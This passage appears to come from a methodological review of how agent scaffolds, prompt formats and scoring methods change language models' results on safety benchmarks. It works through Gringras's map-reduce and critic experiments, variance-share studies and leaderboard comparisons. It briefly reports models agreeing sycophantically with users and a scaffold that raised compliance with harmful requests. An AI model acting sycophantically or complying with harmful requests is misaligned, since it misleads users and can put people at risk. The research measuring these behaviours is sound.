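Adding tools lengthens the context, and adding a scaffold can unintentionally change the prompt format. The clearest case comes from *Safety Under Scaffolding*, in which Gringras (2026) gave six models 2,617 questions from four safety benchmarks, once without a scaffold and once with each of three scaffolds.

An error means something different on each benchmark. BBQ (800 questions) tests for social bias, and the right answer to many of its questions is that the passage doesn't give enough information. TruthfulQA (817 questions) tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The sycophancy questions (500) ask for an opinion after the user has made their own clear, and agreeing with the user counts as an error. XSTest and OR-Bench (500 together) contain 125 harmful requests, which the model should refuse, and 375 harmless ones, which it should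 answer. The first three benchmarks are multiple-choice, so a program can compare the answers with a key. An LLM judge scores the responses to XSTest and OR-Bench.

These are the four configurations:

- In the direct configuration, the model answers in a single call.
- In ReAct, the loop of reasoning and tool calls that Starace also tested, the only tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the prompt, and about a quarter of the runs used one.
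- In the critic scaffold, a second copy of the model reviews the first answer for bias, sycophancy and factual mistakes, and the first copy can then revise it once.
- In map-reduce, the model splits the question into sub-questions, answers each one in a separate call, and combines the results in a final call.

All the combinations produced 62,808 answers. Gringras excluded 2,696 of them, mostly because an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had answered the sycophancy questions meant for Gemini 3 Pro. That left 60,112 answers, including sycophancy answers from only five models.

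### Averages that hide opposite effects

Without a scaffold, 75.9% of answers were safe. ReAct and the critic each lowered this share by 0.8 percentage points. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, which multiplied the error rate by about 1.3.

Failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. Gringras therefore registered a margin of 2 points before collecting the data, and called a scaffold equivalent to the direct configuration only if the whole 90% interval for its effect was inside that margin. ReAct (−1.2 to −0.3) and the critic (−1.4 to −0.3) both passed. But the result applies only to this mix of questions, as the changes on each benchmark show (in percentage points of safe answers):

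| Benchmark | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |

Only four of the twelve effects pass the equivalence test. The critic appears harmless on average because its gain on TruthfulQA offsets much of its loss on BBQ. Map-reduce multiplied the error rate by about 2.2 on TruthfulQA and by about 0.7 on XSTest and OR-Bench.

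The critic probably lowers accuracy on BBQ because of its instructions. When the passage contained the answer, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%, but when it didn't, accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6%. A model told to look for bias may answer "cannot be determined" even when the passage settles the question. In another experiment, on 300 BBQ questions, Gringras changed only the wording of the review instructions. Neutral instructions moved accuracy by less than 4 points for every model. Aggressive instructions to look for bias lowered accuracy for all six models, by 2.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 22 for Mistral Large 2. A multiplier for "adding a critic" therefore also depends on how the critic's prompt is worded.

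Like Starace, Gringras tested for interactions on the log-odds scale. The test statistic was 938.0 for the interaction between scaffold and benchmark (9 degrees of freedom) and 493.2 for the one between scaffold and model (15 degrees of freedom), far above the 5% thresholds of 16.9 and 25.0. Unlike Starace's test, Gringras's tests allow for the correlation between answers to the same question.

### Opposite effects on two models

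The table shows the changes for each model, again in percentage points of safe answers.

| Model | ReAct, all benchmarks | Critic, all benchmarks | Map-reduce, all benchmarks | Map-reduce, sycophancy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 | +1.2 |
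| Llama 4 Maverick | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 | +18.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 | – |

On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus's share of safe answers from 49.0% to 32.2% and raised Llama 4's from 11.0% to 29.8%. This multiplied Opus's error rate by 1.33 and Llama 4's by 0.79. The multiplier for all five models together is 0.99, which hides both effects.

This crossover is far too large to be due to chance. With 500 questions per cell, the 90% intervals are roughly −22 to −12 points for Opus and +15 to +23 for Llama 4, so the crossover easily passes VanderWeele and Knol's check. Unreadable answers can't fully explain it. Under map-reduce, the scoring program could not read about 120 of Opus's multiple-choice answers and counted them as errors. Even if all of these were answers to sycophancy questions, Opus's score on the readable ones would still have fallen by 6 or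 7 points.

Part of Llama 4's gain may come from more random answers rather than better judgment. A model that picked options at random would disagree with the user at least half the time, so more randomness would make Llama 4 look less sycophantic. Randomness can't explain Opus's loss, because Opus started at 49% and random answers would not have lowered its score.

Gringras suggests that the models differ in how much of the user's description they copy into the sub-questions. Opus's sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions for 50% of the items, and Llama 4's for 26%. Opus's answers were safe for 18.7% of those items and 46.0% of the others. The figures for Llama 4 were 12.4% and 35.8%. This explanation is plausible, but Gringras proposed it after seeing the results, and the items where a model copies the description may be harder for other reasons. Another reason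 for doubt is that DeepSeek copied the description most often, for 58% of items, yet lost only 4.2 points.

Gringras built the evaluation software mainly with Opus's help, which is one reason for caution about the Opus results. Excluding Opus from the analysis reduces the average loss from map-reduce from 7.3 to 5.6 points, but the interaction between scaffold and model remains very strong (314.9, with 12 degrees of freedom).

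The effect of a scaffold also varies widely among newer models. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) found that one chemistry scaffold, DrugAgent, raised compliance with direct harmful requests by 70 points for GPT-5.2, 46 for GPT-5.5, 18 for GPT-5.6-Luna and 0 for GPT-6-Luna.

### How map-reduce changes the prompt format

According to a blog post about the project, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), Gringras set out to study scaffolds and came across the role of format by accident while tracing the loss from map-reduce. The trace recorded what each call received in 150 map-reduce runs. In 75 of them, the original question came with answer options. But only 8 of the 423 prompts sent to the workers (the calls that answer the sub-questions) contained any sign of options. The workers therefore answered in their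 own words, and the final call, which received the options, had to match their answers to one of them.

When a developer chooses the map-reduce scaffold, most of the calls silently switch from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. The scaffold therefore changes the level of the format factor, whereas in an interaction each factor stays at the level the experimenter chose.

An invented example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose that removing the options multiplies the error rate by 1.5, that splitting the question multiplies it by 1.2, and that neither effect depends on the other. Map-reduce does both to a multiple-choice question, so it multiplies the error rate by 1.8. An open-ended question has no options to remove, so map-reduce only splits it and multiplies the error rate by 1.2.

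| | No scaffold | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 10% | 10% × 1.5 × 1.2 = 18% |
| Open-ended | 15% | 15% × 1.2 = 18% |

An analyst who doesn't notice the missing options will record a map-reduce multiplier of 1.8 from the multiple-choice row, although the map-reduce result there mostly belongs in the open-ended row. Applying that multiplier to the open-ended question counts the loss of the options twice and gives a prediction of 27% instead of 18%. The resulting interaction ratio R of 0.67 looks like a sizeable interaction, even though neither effect depends on the other.

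The remedy also depends on the cause. A developer has to measure the combinations they plan to use if scaffold and format truly interact, but can try passing on the missing part of the prompt if the scaffold is discarding it.

### Restoring the answer options

Gringras did this by adding the options to every worker's prompt, with an instruction to consider them. Five models answered 100 BBQ and 100 TruthfulQA questions. These are the error rates:

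| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.5% | 21.5% | 7.0% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 19.0% | 49.5% | 29.5% | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 15.5% | 33.0% | 22.0% | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.0% | 27.0% | 21.0% | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 21.0% | 28.5% | 28.5% | 0% |

Restoring the options reduced the map-reduce multiplier from 3.9 to 1.3 for Opus but had no effect for Llama 4. The estimates of the share recovered are imprecise, but the 95% intervals for Opus (75% to 103%) and GPT-5.2 (4% to 67%) don't overlap. The models therefore seem to differ in how much the missing options hurt their performance, as well as in how much map-reduce hurts it overall.

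An earlier version of the paper treated the recovered part of the loss as a measurement artifact and the rest as damage to the model's reasoning. The current version rightly drops this division. The new prompts also told the workers to consider the options, and that instruction may have helped by itself. The remaining loss could have several causes, such as sub-questions that leave out important context. The test also provides no evidence about sycophancy, where the effects of map-reduce differed most between models.

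Longer reasoning alone doesn't seem to cause the loss. On another set of 200 questions, asking for step-by-step reasoning while leaving the question and options intact changed accuracy by −0.4 to +5.5 points, depending on the model, whereas map-reduce lowered it by 5.5 to 30 points.

### A case where the conditions look separable

Gringras also ran a smaller experiment that controls the format properly. Five models each answered 220 questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form, with and without an aggregation scaffold. This scaffold is map-reduce without the splitting. Three calls each receive the full question, including any options, and a fourth combines their answers. The table shows the number of safe or correct answers out of 1,100.

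| | No scaffold | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 772 | 772 |
| Open-ended | 843 | 837 |

The corresponding error counts are 328 and 328 for multiple choice, and 257 and 263 for open-ended questions. R is therefore (263 × 328) / (257 × 328), or about 1.02, so format and scaffold look separable in these totals. If the answers were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 0.84 to 1.25.

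This is an easy test of whether the effects of format and scaffold are separable, because the scaffold has almost no average effect in either format (its multiplier is close to 1 in both rows). The result doesn't show that the two effects would be separable with a scaffold that changes the error rate substantially.

Opposite effects on different models or benchmarks could also cancel out in the totals. With aggregation, the number of safe open-ended answers on sycophancy fell from 191 to 182 out of 350, while the number of correct open-ended answers to factual questions about AI rose from 37 to 39 out of 50. Both changes could be due to chance, but the experiment is too small to rule out moderate effects on single models or benchmarks.

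Format itself had very different effects across the five tests, two of which (the AI questions and MMLU) measure knowledge and not safety:

| Test | Errors, multiple choice | Errors, open-ended | Multiplier for open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 5.7% | 0.8% | 0.15 |
| Sycophancy | 66.3% | 46.7% | 0.70 |
| TruthfulQA | 20.7% | 15.0% | 0.73 |
| Factual questions about AI | 23.0% | 24.0% | 1.04 |
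| MMLU | 14.6% | 23.8% | 1.63 |

Open-ended questions produced fewer errors on BBQ and TruthfulQA, but map-reduce produced more, even though its workers answer in open-ended form. Applying the open-ended multiplier would therefore get the direction of the map-reduce effect wrong. The harm seems to come from mixing formats, since workers answer fragments without the options and the final call must still choose one.

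Format also changed which model looked safest. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 led Opus by 57% to 42% in multiple-choice form, but Opus led by 75% to 60% in open-ended form. This reversal passes VanderWeele and Knol's check even if the two answers to each question (with and without aggregation) are counted as one observation.

### Differences in scoring

A program checked the multiple-choice answers against a key, while an LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored the open-ended ones, with separate instructions for each benchmark. The multipliers in the last table therefore combine the effect of format with any difference in strictness between the two scorers.

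Gringras argued in the blog post that a lenient judge was an unlikely explanation, because scores for open-ended answers were lower on MMLU and almost unchanged on the AI questions. The paper now treats this argument more cautiously, since a judge can be lenient on one benchmark and strict on another. A language model checked 30 of the open-ended BBQ answers and found no lenient verdicts, but the sample is small, and blind grading by people would be a better test.

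The multiple-choice scores are also open to some doubt. The blog post gave 83.0% safe answers for BBQ in multiple-choice form, but the paper gives 94.3%. Both give 99.2% for the open-ended form. With the correction, the multiple-choice error rate is about 7 times the open-ended rate, instead of about 20 times. The score probably changed because the program now extracts or counts answers differently, which can have a large effect. Llama 4, for example, often reasons at length before it answers, and taking the last answer in its text instead of an earlier one raised its BBQ accuracy from 76.7% to 93.0% in one set of runs.

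R is less vulnerable to this problem than the format multipliers are. It compares aggregation against no scaffold within each format, so a judge that misses the same fraction of errors in both open-ended cells leaves R unchanged. This no longer holds if the scaffold changes the answers in a way that affects the judge, for example by making them longer.

That happened with the requests in XSTest and OR-Bench. Gringras first scored the responses with a classifier that matched typical refusal phrases, then replaced it with an LLM judge, as the registered plan required. The classifier tended to mislabel long, explanatory refusals as partial compliance. Using it would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. For example, under a scaffold, DeepSeek became 14.2 points more permissive on borderline requests according to the classifier, but 3.6 points stricter according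 to the judge. The share of worker calls that appeared to leak harmful information was 39.3% with the classifier and 4.4% with the judge.

This kind of scoring error can produce a false interaction by itself. If a scaffold makes one model's refusals longer than another's, the classifier's scores will make the scaffold appear to weaken the first model's safety more, even if both models refuse the same requests. Collecting more answers would only make the false interaction look more certain.

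Counting unreadable answers as errors can also reverse an effect. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, ReAct raised Gemini 3 Pro's share of safe answers by 0.6 points when Gringras left out unreadable answers, but lowered it by 1.6 points when they counted as errors. ReAct had made more of Gemini's answers unreadable (3.4% instead of 1.0%).

The most extreme case came from a side experiment with commercial agent frameworks, in which CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK seemed to differ by 48 points on the factual questions about AI. The scoring program searched each answer for a single capital letter, so when an answer began with "I can determine that", it recorded the pronoun "I" as the chosen option. CrewAI's answers were mostly one letter long, so the bug hardly affected them. Correcting it reduced the gap to 15 points. Gringras found the bug by reading the answers, after a check of how the results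 varied across several hundred ways of analysing the data had not revealed it.

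## Studies that divide the variance in scores

The tests that Starace and Gringras ran show that conditions interact, but a test statistic grows with the number of answers, so it can be very large even when the interaction is small. Other researchers have tried to measure how much interactions matter by calculating variance shares, which are the fractions of the spread in a set of scores that come from each condition, each combination of conditions, and chance.

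### Splitting the spread step by step

The usual method is analysis of variance. Suppose an experimenter tests one model with short and long contexts and with good and poor formats, and runs each combination twice. These are the invented error rates:

| | Good format | Poor format | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short context | 3%, 5% | 7%, 9% | 6% |
| Long context | 11%, 13% | 23%, 25% | 18% |
| Average | 8% | 16% | 12% |

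The overall average is 12%. Short contexts average 6 points below it and long contexts 6 points above, so the main effect of length is 6 points in either direction. The main effect of format is 4 points in either direction.

If context and format had only their separate effects, short context with good format would have an error rate of 12 − 6 − 4 = 2%. Its two runs average 4%, which is 2 points higher. The same calculation leaves a gap of 2 points, up or down, in each of the other cells, and these gaps are the interaction. Each run also differs from its cell's average by 1 point, and this difference is the residual.

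The last step is to square these distances and add them up over the eight runs:

| Source | Distance in each run | Sum of squares | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context length | 6 points | 288 | 63% |
| Format | 4 points | 128 | 28% |
| Interaction | 2 points | 32 | 7% |
| Residual | 1 point | 8 | 2% |

The four sums add up to 456, which is also the sum of every run's squared distance from 12%. The two totals match because every cell has the same number of runs.

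### What a variance share leaves out

In the invented table, long context always triples the average error rate and poor format always doubles it, so the conditions are perfectly separable (R = 1). The analysis still shows an interaction because it tests whether the effects add up in percentage points. The interaction disappears if the analysis uses the logarithms of the cell averages instead.

You can't calculate the multipliers from the shares either. If every error rate were 40 points higher, all the distances and shares would stay the same, but long context would multiply the error rate by only 1.2 with good format and 1.3 with poor format, and R would rise to 1.13. Squaring also removes the direction of an effect, so you can't tell from a 28% share for format which format is better.

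A factor's share of the variance also depends on which levels the experimenter picked. Suppose "long" had meant a moderately long context, with average error rates of 6% with good format and 12% with poor format. The share for length would fall from 63% to 23% and the share for format would rise from 28% to 64%, although poor format would still double the error rate. Neither version would measure error rates in contexts longer than the ones tested.

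### Three small models and 612 cells

*SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) reports some of the largest interaction shares. The study tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on five benchmarks covering truthfulness, social bias, hate speech and needless refusals. It varied the prompt template, the number of worked examples, the decoding setting (how randomly the model chooses words) and the scoring method, for 612 cells in all.

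The analysis of variance covers the 432 cells in which the model wrote its answer freely and a program extracted it. In this table, the residual is whatever the other three columns leave over:

| Benchmark | Model | Template, decoding and examples | Two-way interactions | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 9.1% | 34.7% | 44.8% | 11.4% |
| ToxiGen | 1.8% | 26.6% | 48.4% | 23.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 25.4% | 18.7% | 41.0% | 14.9% |
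| XSTest | 9.3% | 22.2% | 53.9% | 14.6% |

On every benchmark except TruthfulQA, interactions account for more of the variance than all the main effects combined. The interaction column combines three terms that pair the model with a setting, such as the template, with two that pair settings with each other. Only the last two matter to an analyst who keeps a separate table of multipliers for each model, and the total of 41–54% doesn't show how much they contribute.

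Each cell enters the analysis as a single score, so the residual mixes chance with the interactions the analysis leaves out, such as those among three conditions. This seems to be a limited problem for the main result. The residual has 72 degrees of freedom and the interactions have 26, so even if the whole residual were chance, noise of that size would account for only about 4 to 8 points of the interaction shares. Unreadable answers can't explain the result on BBQ or TruthfulQA, since the program could read essentially all the answers on those two benchmarks.

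Software errors are harder to rule out. An earlier version of the code cut off the end of long prompts, sometimes removing the question. Fixing this and several smaller bugs changed some scores by up to 51 points. The largest changes were mostly in prompts with five worked examples or a request for step-by-step reasoning, and they affected Yi-1.5 more than the other two models. In the uncorrected data, these errors would have looked like an interaction between model, template and number of examples.

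Li and colleagues also checked how often the models' ranking changed. On XSTest, all six possible rankings of the three models appeared at least once across the 48 configurations. This can happen easily, because a ranking counts even if only one configuration produces it, and a few changed answers out of 295 can swap two models with similar scores. Without the most random decoding setting, five rankings remained.

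Reversals were much more frequent on TruthfulQA. For one pair of models, the model that lost more often still scored higher in 23 of 48 configurations. Much of this came from the scoring method. When the score depended only on which answer option the model assigned the highest probability, the ordering was the same in all 12 configurations. Switching between the two scoring methods changed one model's score by up to 47 points.

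The models were small, and the researchers had compressed them to 4 bits per parameter to run on consumer hardware. Compression probably has little effect on the rankings, since uncompressed models gave the same ordering in 17 of 18 comparisons in a check on 54 cells. Model size seems to matter more. Moving from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to the 32-billion one shrank the range of scores over a few basic configurations from 35 to 7 points on XSTest, but widened it from 49 to 63 points on TruthfulQA. The two Yi models showed the same pattern. The interaction shares may therefore well differ for larger models, and the direction of the difference may depend on the benchmark.

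### Rating scales, tasks and models

The choice of model accounts for much less of the variance with newer models and a different kind of task. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, to rate texts for political leaning, sentiment or toxicity. They used 16 rating scales, which differed in the number of points, whether decimals were allowed and whether the scale included negative numbers. Only some of the prompts contained a detailed rubric.

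Their analysis doesn't divide the variance in the ratings themselves. It compares pairs of scales that differ in one respect, and measures how much the ratings of the same texts change. One measure is the average distance a rating moves after conversion to a scale from 0 to 1, which was about 0.10. The other is the share of texts that move between the low, middle and high thirds of the scale, which was about 20%. The table divides the variance in 1,200 measurements of each kind:

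| Source | Distance moved | Texts changing category |
|---|---|---|
| Scale design | 40.3% | 8.9% |
| Task | 29.7% | 58.9% |
| Model | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| Prompting strategy | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Scale design × task | 15.8% | 16.0% |
| Scale design × model | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| Scale design × prompting strategy | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| All other interactions | 7.2% | 11.3% |

On both measures, scale design interacts about four times as strongly with the task as with the model, and hardly at all with the prompting strategy. The interaction with the task comes mainly from toxicity ratings. On scales that allowed decimals, the models placed 47–52% of comments in the high category if the scale included negative numbers, and 12–22% if it didn't. They seem to have used zero to mean "not toxic" even when it was the middle of the scale.

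The interaction with the task is larger than its row in the table shows. Each measurement is the effect of changing the scale, so a main effect of task means changing the scale matters more for some tasks than others. In the original ratings, that is also an interaction between scale and task.

The small shares for the model need a similar caveat because neither measure records whether ratings rise or fall. If a new scale raised every rating from one model by 0.1 and lowered every rating from another by 0.1, the two models would look equally sensitive, so the analysis can't rule out a crossover between models. It also measures consistency rather than error rates, and a consistent rating can still be wrong.

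### Interactions with individual questions

Hua and colleagues' human check showed that average scores can stay stable while individual answers change. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right with each of two prompts, but gets a completely different 20 wrong with each. The multiplier for switching prompts is 1, yet the choice of prompt determines whether the model is right on 40 of the 100 questions. In an analysis of the individual answers, the interaction between prompt and question accounts for 62.5% of the variance, and the main effect of the prompt accounts for none.

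This matters to a risk analyst because a deployment rarely has the same mix of questions as a benchmark. If most of the questions that fail with the first prompt involve dates, the two prompts will perform very differently in a system that mainly handles dates. Similarly, conditions whose effects look additive, or separable, on the benchmark's average may interact in the deployment.

For each model and benchmark, *Brittlebench* (Romanou and colleagues) divides the variance in whether answers are right or wrong into differences between questions and changes on the same question when its prompt is altered. Changes on the same question make up about half of the variance for most of the open models and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

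That part combines the main effect of the prompt, its interaction with the question, and chance. Each altered question ran only once, so the researchers call it an upper limit on the prompt's effect. It made up over half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA. The researchers suggest that many models now know the material on these benchmarks about equally well, so the models differ mainly in robustness. Guessing seems at least as likely an explanation on GPQA, as it did for Gemma-2's unstable answers.

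Romanou and colleagues also tested one small model, Qwen3-8B, on MMLU questions with pairs of alterations. Some pairs lowered accuracy by about 45%, far more than either alteration alone. The larger loss isn't enough to show an interaction, since two separate losses would also add up. But the result sometimes depended on which alteration came first. Multiplying accuracy by a fixed factor for each alteration can't reproduce that, because the product is the same in either order.

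Separating chance from the other sources of variance requires repeated runs of the same setup. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran each of 10 reasoning strategies 30 times with GPT-4.1 Nano, and each of 12 models 30 times with a direct prompt, on six benchmarks. The largest sources of variance included the difficulty of the questions and how the effect of the strategy or model changed with the benchmark and the question. Differences between repeated runs accounted for only 1.2% of the variance when the strategy varied and 0.6% when the model varied.

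Chance affects scores more than the share for repeats suggests, because that share captures only whether a whole run went better or worse than usual. When a model answers the same question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next, most of that difference is counted in the residual, which was 24.8% for strategies and 26.7% for models. These changes only partly cancel out over many questions. On HotpotQA, the best strategy outscored its nearest rival in just 77% of paired runs.

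### Judges and averages

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) attributes far less of the variance to prompts. He tested three models on 200 MMLU questions with four prompts. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, the interaction between question and model for 10.5%, and all the terms involving prompts together for 2.7%.

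Messing and *Brittlebench*, which both used MMLU, differ less than they seem to. Messing's prompts were four sensible ways to ask a question, whereas *Brittlebench* also introduced typos and split words. Messing also divides the variance in the average score, where many differences between single answers cancel out, while *Brittlebench* divides the variance in the single answers themselves.

Each source's share of the variance can depend on how many questions and prompts a score averages over. Suppose that question difficulty and the interaction between question and prompt each contribute a variance of 0.1 to a single answer, so that each has a share of 50%. In an average over 200 questions and four prompts, difficulty contributes 0.1 / 200 and the interaction contributes 0.1 / 800. The interaction's share falls to 20%, even though the model hasn't changed.

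In another experiment, Messing had three LLM judges decide whether 141 responses from *AILuminate*, a safety benchmark, were safe. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average, and the interaction between judge and response for another 16.7%. The wording of the judge's prompt contributed less than 0.5% by itself, but its interaction with the judge contributed 12.4%. Prompt wording therefore mattered mainly because it affected the judges differently.

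### One observation per cell

Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, give the clearest example of an interaction that appears only at the level of individual cases. Using several prompts, they had 16 models read transcripts of mathematics lessons from US primary schools and rate seven aspects of the teaching. They measured error as the squared difference between each rating and a statistical estimate of how much the teacher's pupils had learned that year.

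The interaction between model and prompt accounted for 2% of the variance in these errors (95% interval 0 to 4%), so changing the prompt had nearly the same effect on every model when averaged over lessons. But the interaction between model, prompt and lesson accounted for 14% (4 to 17%). The combination of model and prompt that came closest varied by lesson, so finding a good combination on one set of lessons would be of limited help with the next.

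The largest share of the variance, 24%, comes from the interaction of all four factors (model, prompt, aspect of teaching and lesson) together with noise. Hardy and Kim report these two as one number because one rating per cell isn't enough to separate them. If the error in a cell is 5 and the simpler effects add up to 3, the remaining 2 could be all interaction, all noise, or any combination that adds up to 2.

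The only direct way to separate a cell's interaction from its noise is to run the same cell again, because only the noise changes between runs. Adding more lessons wouldn't help, since every new cell brings its own unknown interaction and its own noise. In the invented table at the start, running each cell twice made it possible to separate the 7% for the interaction from the 2% for the residual. That table has only two conditions, so a single run per cell would have left no way to tell whether they interacted at all.

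Simpler interactions are less affected by this problem. For example, the estimate of the interaction between model and prompt averages over every lesson and every aspect of teaching, so most of the noise cancels out. Without repeats, an experimenter can therefore still estimate interactions between pairs of conditions, but has to assume that the highest-order interaction is small or leave it mixed with the noise.

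### Why the shares disagree

Prompts account for 2.7% of the variance in one of these studies and up to about half in another. Some of this gap comes from analyzing single answers rather than averages, but much of it comes from the levels chosen for each factor, such as which prompts to include. Messing originally had a fifth MMLU prompt that didn't ask for a letter as the answer, so many responses were cut off before the model gave one. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share for prompts from 2.7% to 70%. He excluded that prompt because it changed the answer format, which is reasonable in a study of wording. Someone estimating how often deployed systems fail might want to keep it, since developers make such mistakes.

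Each factor's share of the variance also depends on which models a study includes. The three models in *SafetyRepro* had similar scores on ToxiGen, so model choice accounted for only 1.8% of the variance and the other shares had to be large. Li and colleagues calculate that the settings explain 14.9 times as much variance as the model, but their interval for this ratio runs from 3 to 249. By contrast, the average scores of the 12 models in *ReasonBENCH* ranged from 0.23 to 0.76. Adding one very weak model to *SafetyRepro* would increase the share due to model choice and could shrink the rest, even if the original three models' scores did not change.

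The results also depend on which tasks a study includes. Much of the interaction between scale and task in Jo and colleagues' results comes from toxicity, and a study of political leaning and sentiment alone would probably have found a much smaller interaction. The scale on which scores are analyzed matters too. When Messing repeated the MMLU analysis on the log-odds scale, the share of variance due to prompts rose from 2.7% to 6.1%, even though the answers were the same.

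A standard deviation in percentage points avoids some of these problems because it doesn't shrink when another source of variance grows. Messing analysed 22,198 attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, by 17 models with six scaffolds. The interaction between model and scaffold had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The leaderboard's intervals reflect only repeated runs of the same tasks, and they separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also allowed for the choice of tasks and this interaction, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

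## Comparisons across model families and releases

Messing's 3.5 points measure how much scaffold effects typically vary between models. An analyst usually has the narrower problem of applying a multiplier measured on one model to another company's model or to the next release of the same model. Most of the evidence about scaffolds comes from leaderboards, which were not designed to test whether multipliers transfer in this way, but there are a few direct tests for prompts.

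### Scaffold gaps for the same model

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran 9 models on 9 agent benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 attempts, and tested many of the models with two scaffolds. On Online Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on live websites, the scaffolds were SeeAct, which relies on screenshots, and Browser-Use, a browser automation framework. These are the error rates for seven models:

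| Model | SeeAct | Browser-Use | Multiplier for switching to Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.7% | 68.0% | 1.18 |
| o3 | 61.0% | 71.0% | 1.16 |
| o4-mini (low effort) | 68.3% | 81.7% | 1.20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.7% | 63.7% | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.3% | 60.0% | 0.95 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.7% | 61.7% | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.3% | 71.0% | 0.97 |

Switching from SeeAct to Browser-Use lowered GPT-5's accuracy (90% interval −17 to −4 points) and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's (+4 to +16 points), a crossover that passes VanderWeele and Knol's check. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that Claude models do better with Browser-Use and OpenAI models with SeeAct. But GPT-4.1, the only OpenAI model in the table that does not reason at length before answering, did better with Browser-Use. The pattern may therefore not depend only on which company made the model, although GPT-4.1's 6-point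 gap could be due to chance.

On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, the specialised scaffold SWE-Agent beat a general-purpose one in 11 of 12 comparisons, but by very different amounts. Claude Opus 4.1 and o4-mini (low effort) both solved 54% of the tasks with SWE-Agent. With the general-purpose scaffold, Opus solved 42% and o4-mini only 6%. Switching to SWE-Agent therefore multiplied Opus's error rate by 0.79 and o4-mini's by 0.49. Applying one model's multiplier to the other would give the right direction of change but the wrong size.

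The largest reversal, on GAIA, is less convincing. Switching from the general-purpose scaffold to Open Deep Research raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 30.3% to 57.6%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet with high reasoning fell from 64.2% to 35.8%. But Opus 4 with high reasoning scored 64.8% with the general-purpose scaffold, more than twice its score without high reasoning, so something may have gone wrong in the 30.3% run. If that run is excluded, no model in the paper gains more than about a point from Open Deep Research. The scaffold's effect still varies by model, since it made almost no difference to GPT-4.1, but little evidence remains that it helps some models and hurts others.

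Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, in *Just a Wrapper?*, analysed data from the same leaderboard and concluded that a scaffold can help some models and hinder others. On GAIA, two models had only about a 58% chance of keeping the same order when the scaffold changed; unrelated rankings would give 50%. Because the data are the same, the analysis does not independently confirm the leaderboard's results. Where a model was run both with and without high reasoning, the researchers kept the better run, so some scaffold comparisons may mix reasoning settings.

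In the leaderboard paper, the benefit was more uniform on ScienceAgentBench, a test of data analysis. The specialised scaffold improved all seven model configurations tested with both scaffolds, multiplying their error rates by 0.74 to 0.93. These ratios understate the differences between configurations because most of the error rates were above 70%. The odds of success rose by a factor of 4.6 for o3 but only 1.4 for o4-mini with high effort.

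Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmarks, reports that changing the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified made a difference of up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model. These figures don't show whether the same scaffold was best for both models, and they can't be converted into multipliers without the underlying scores.

### Why leaderboard gaps are hard to interpret

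When developers publish their own results, each team chooses its own scaffold, budget and settings. Kapoor and colleagues found that, on only two of their nine benchmarks, earlier work had tested four or more of the models they evaluated with the same scaffold. Their leaderboard removes much of this problem because one team ran all the evaluations, but other problems remain.

Differences in cost can complicate comparisons. On Online Mind2Web, running Claude Sonnet 4 cost $246 with SeeAct and $1,577 with Browser-Use. A scaffold may improve a model's accuracy simply by letting it do more work, so an equal spending limit could change the result. Reasoning settings aren't equivalent either, since "high" meant 4,096 reasoning tokens for the Claude models, while OpenAI doesn't disclose its limits.

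Software failures can also look like scaffold effects. If an agent reaches a provider's rate limit and gives up without reporting it, the leaderboard records a wrong answer. Mistakes in a scaffold can also inflate scores. One scaffold for a customer-service benchmark included examples from the test in its prompt, and the team discovered this only after spending about $1,000 on the evaluations, then removed the results. Most of the remaining configurations ran only once because repeats were too expensive, so the team often couldn't directly measure how much a score would vary between runs.

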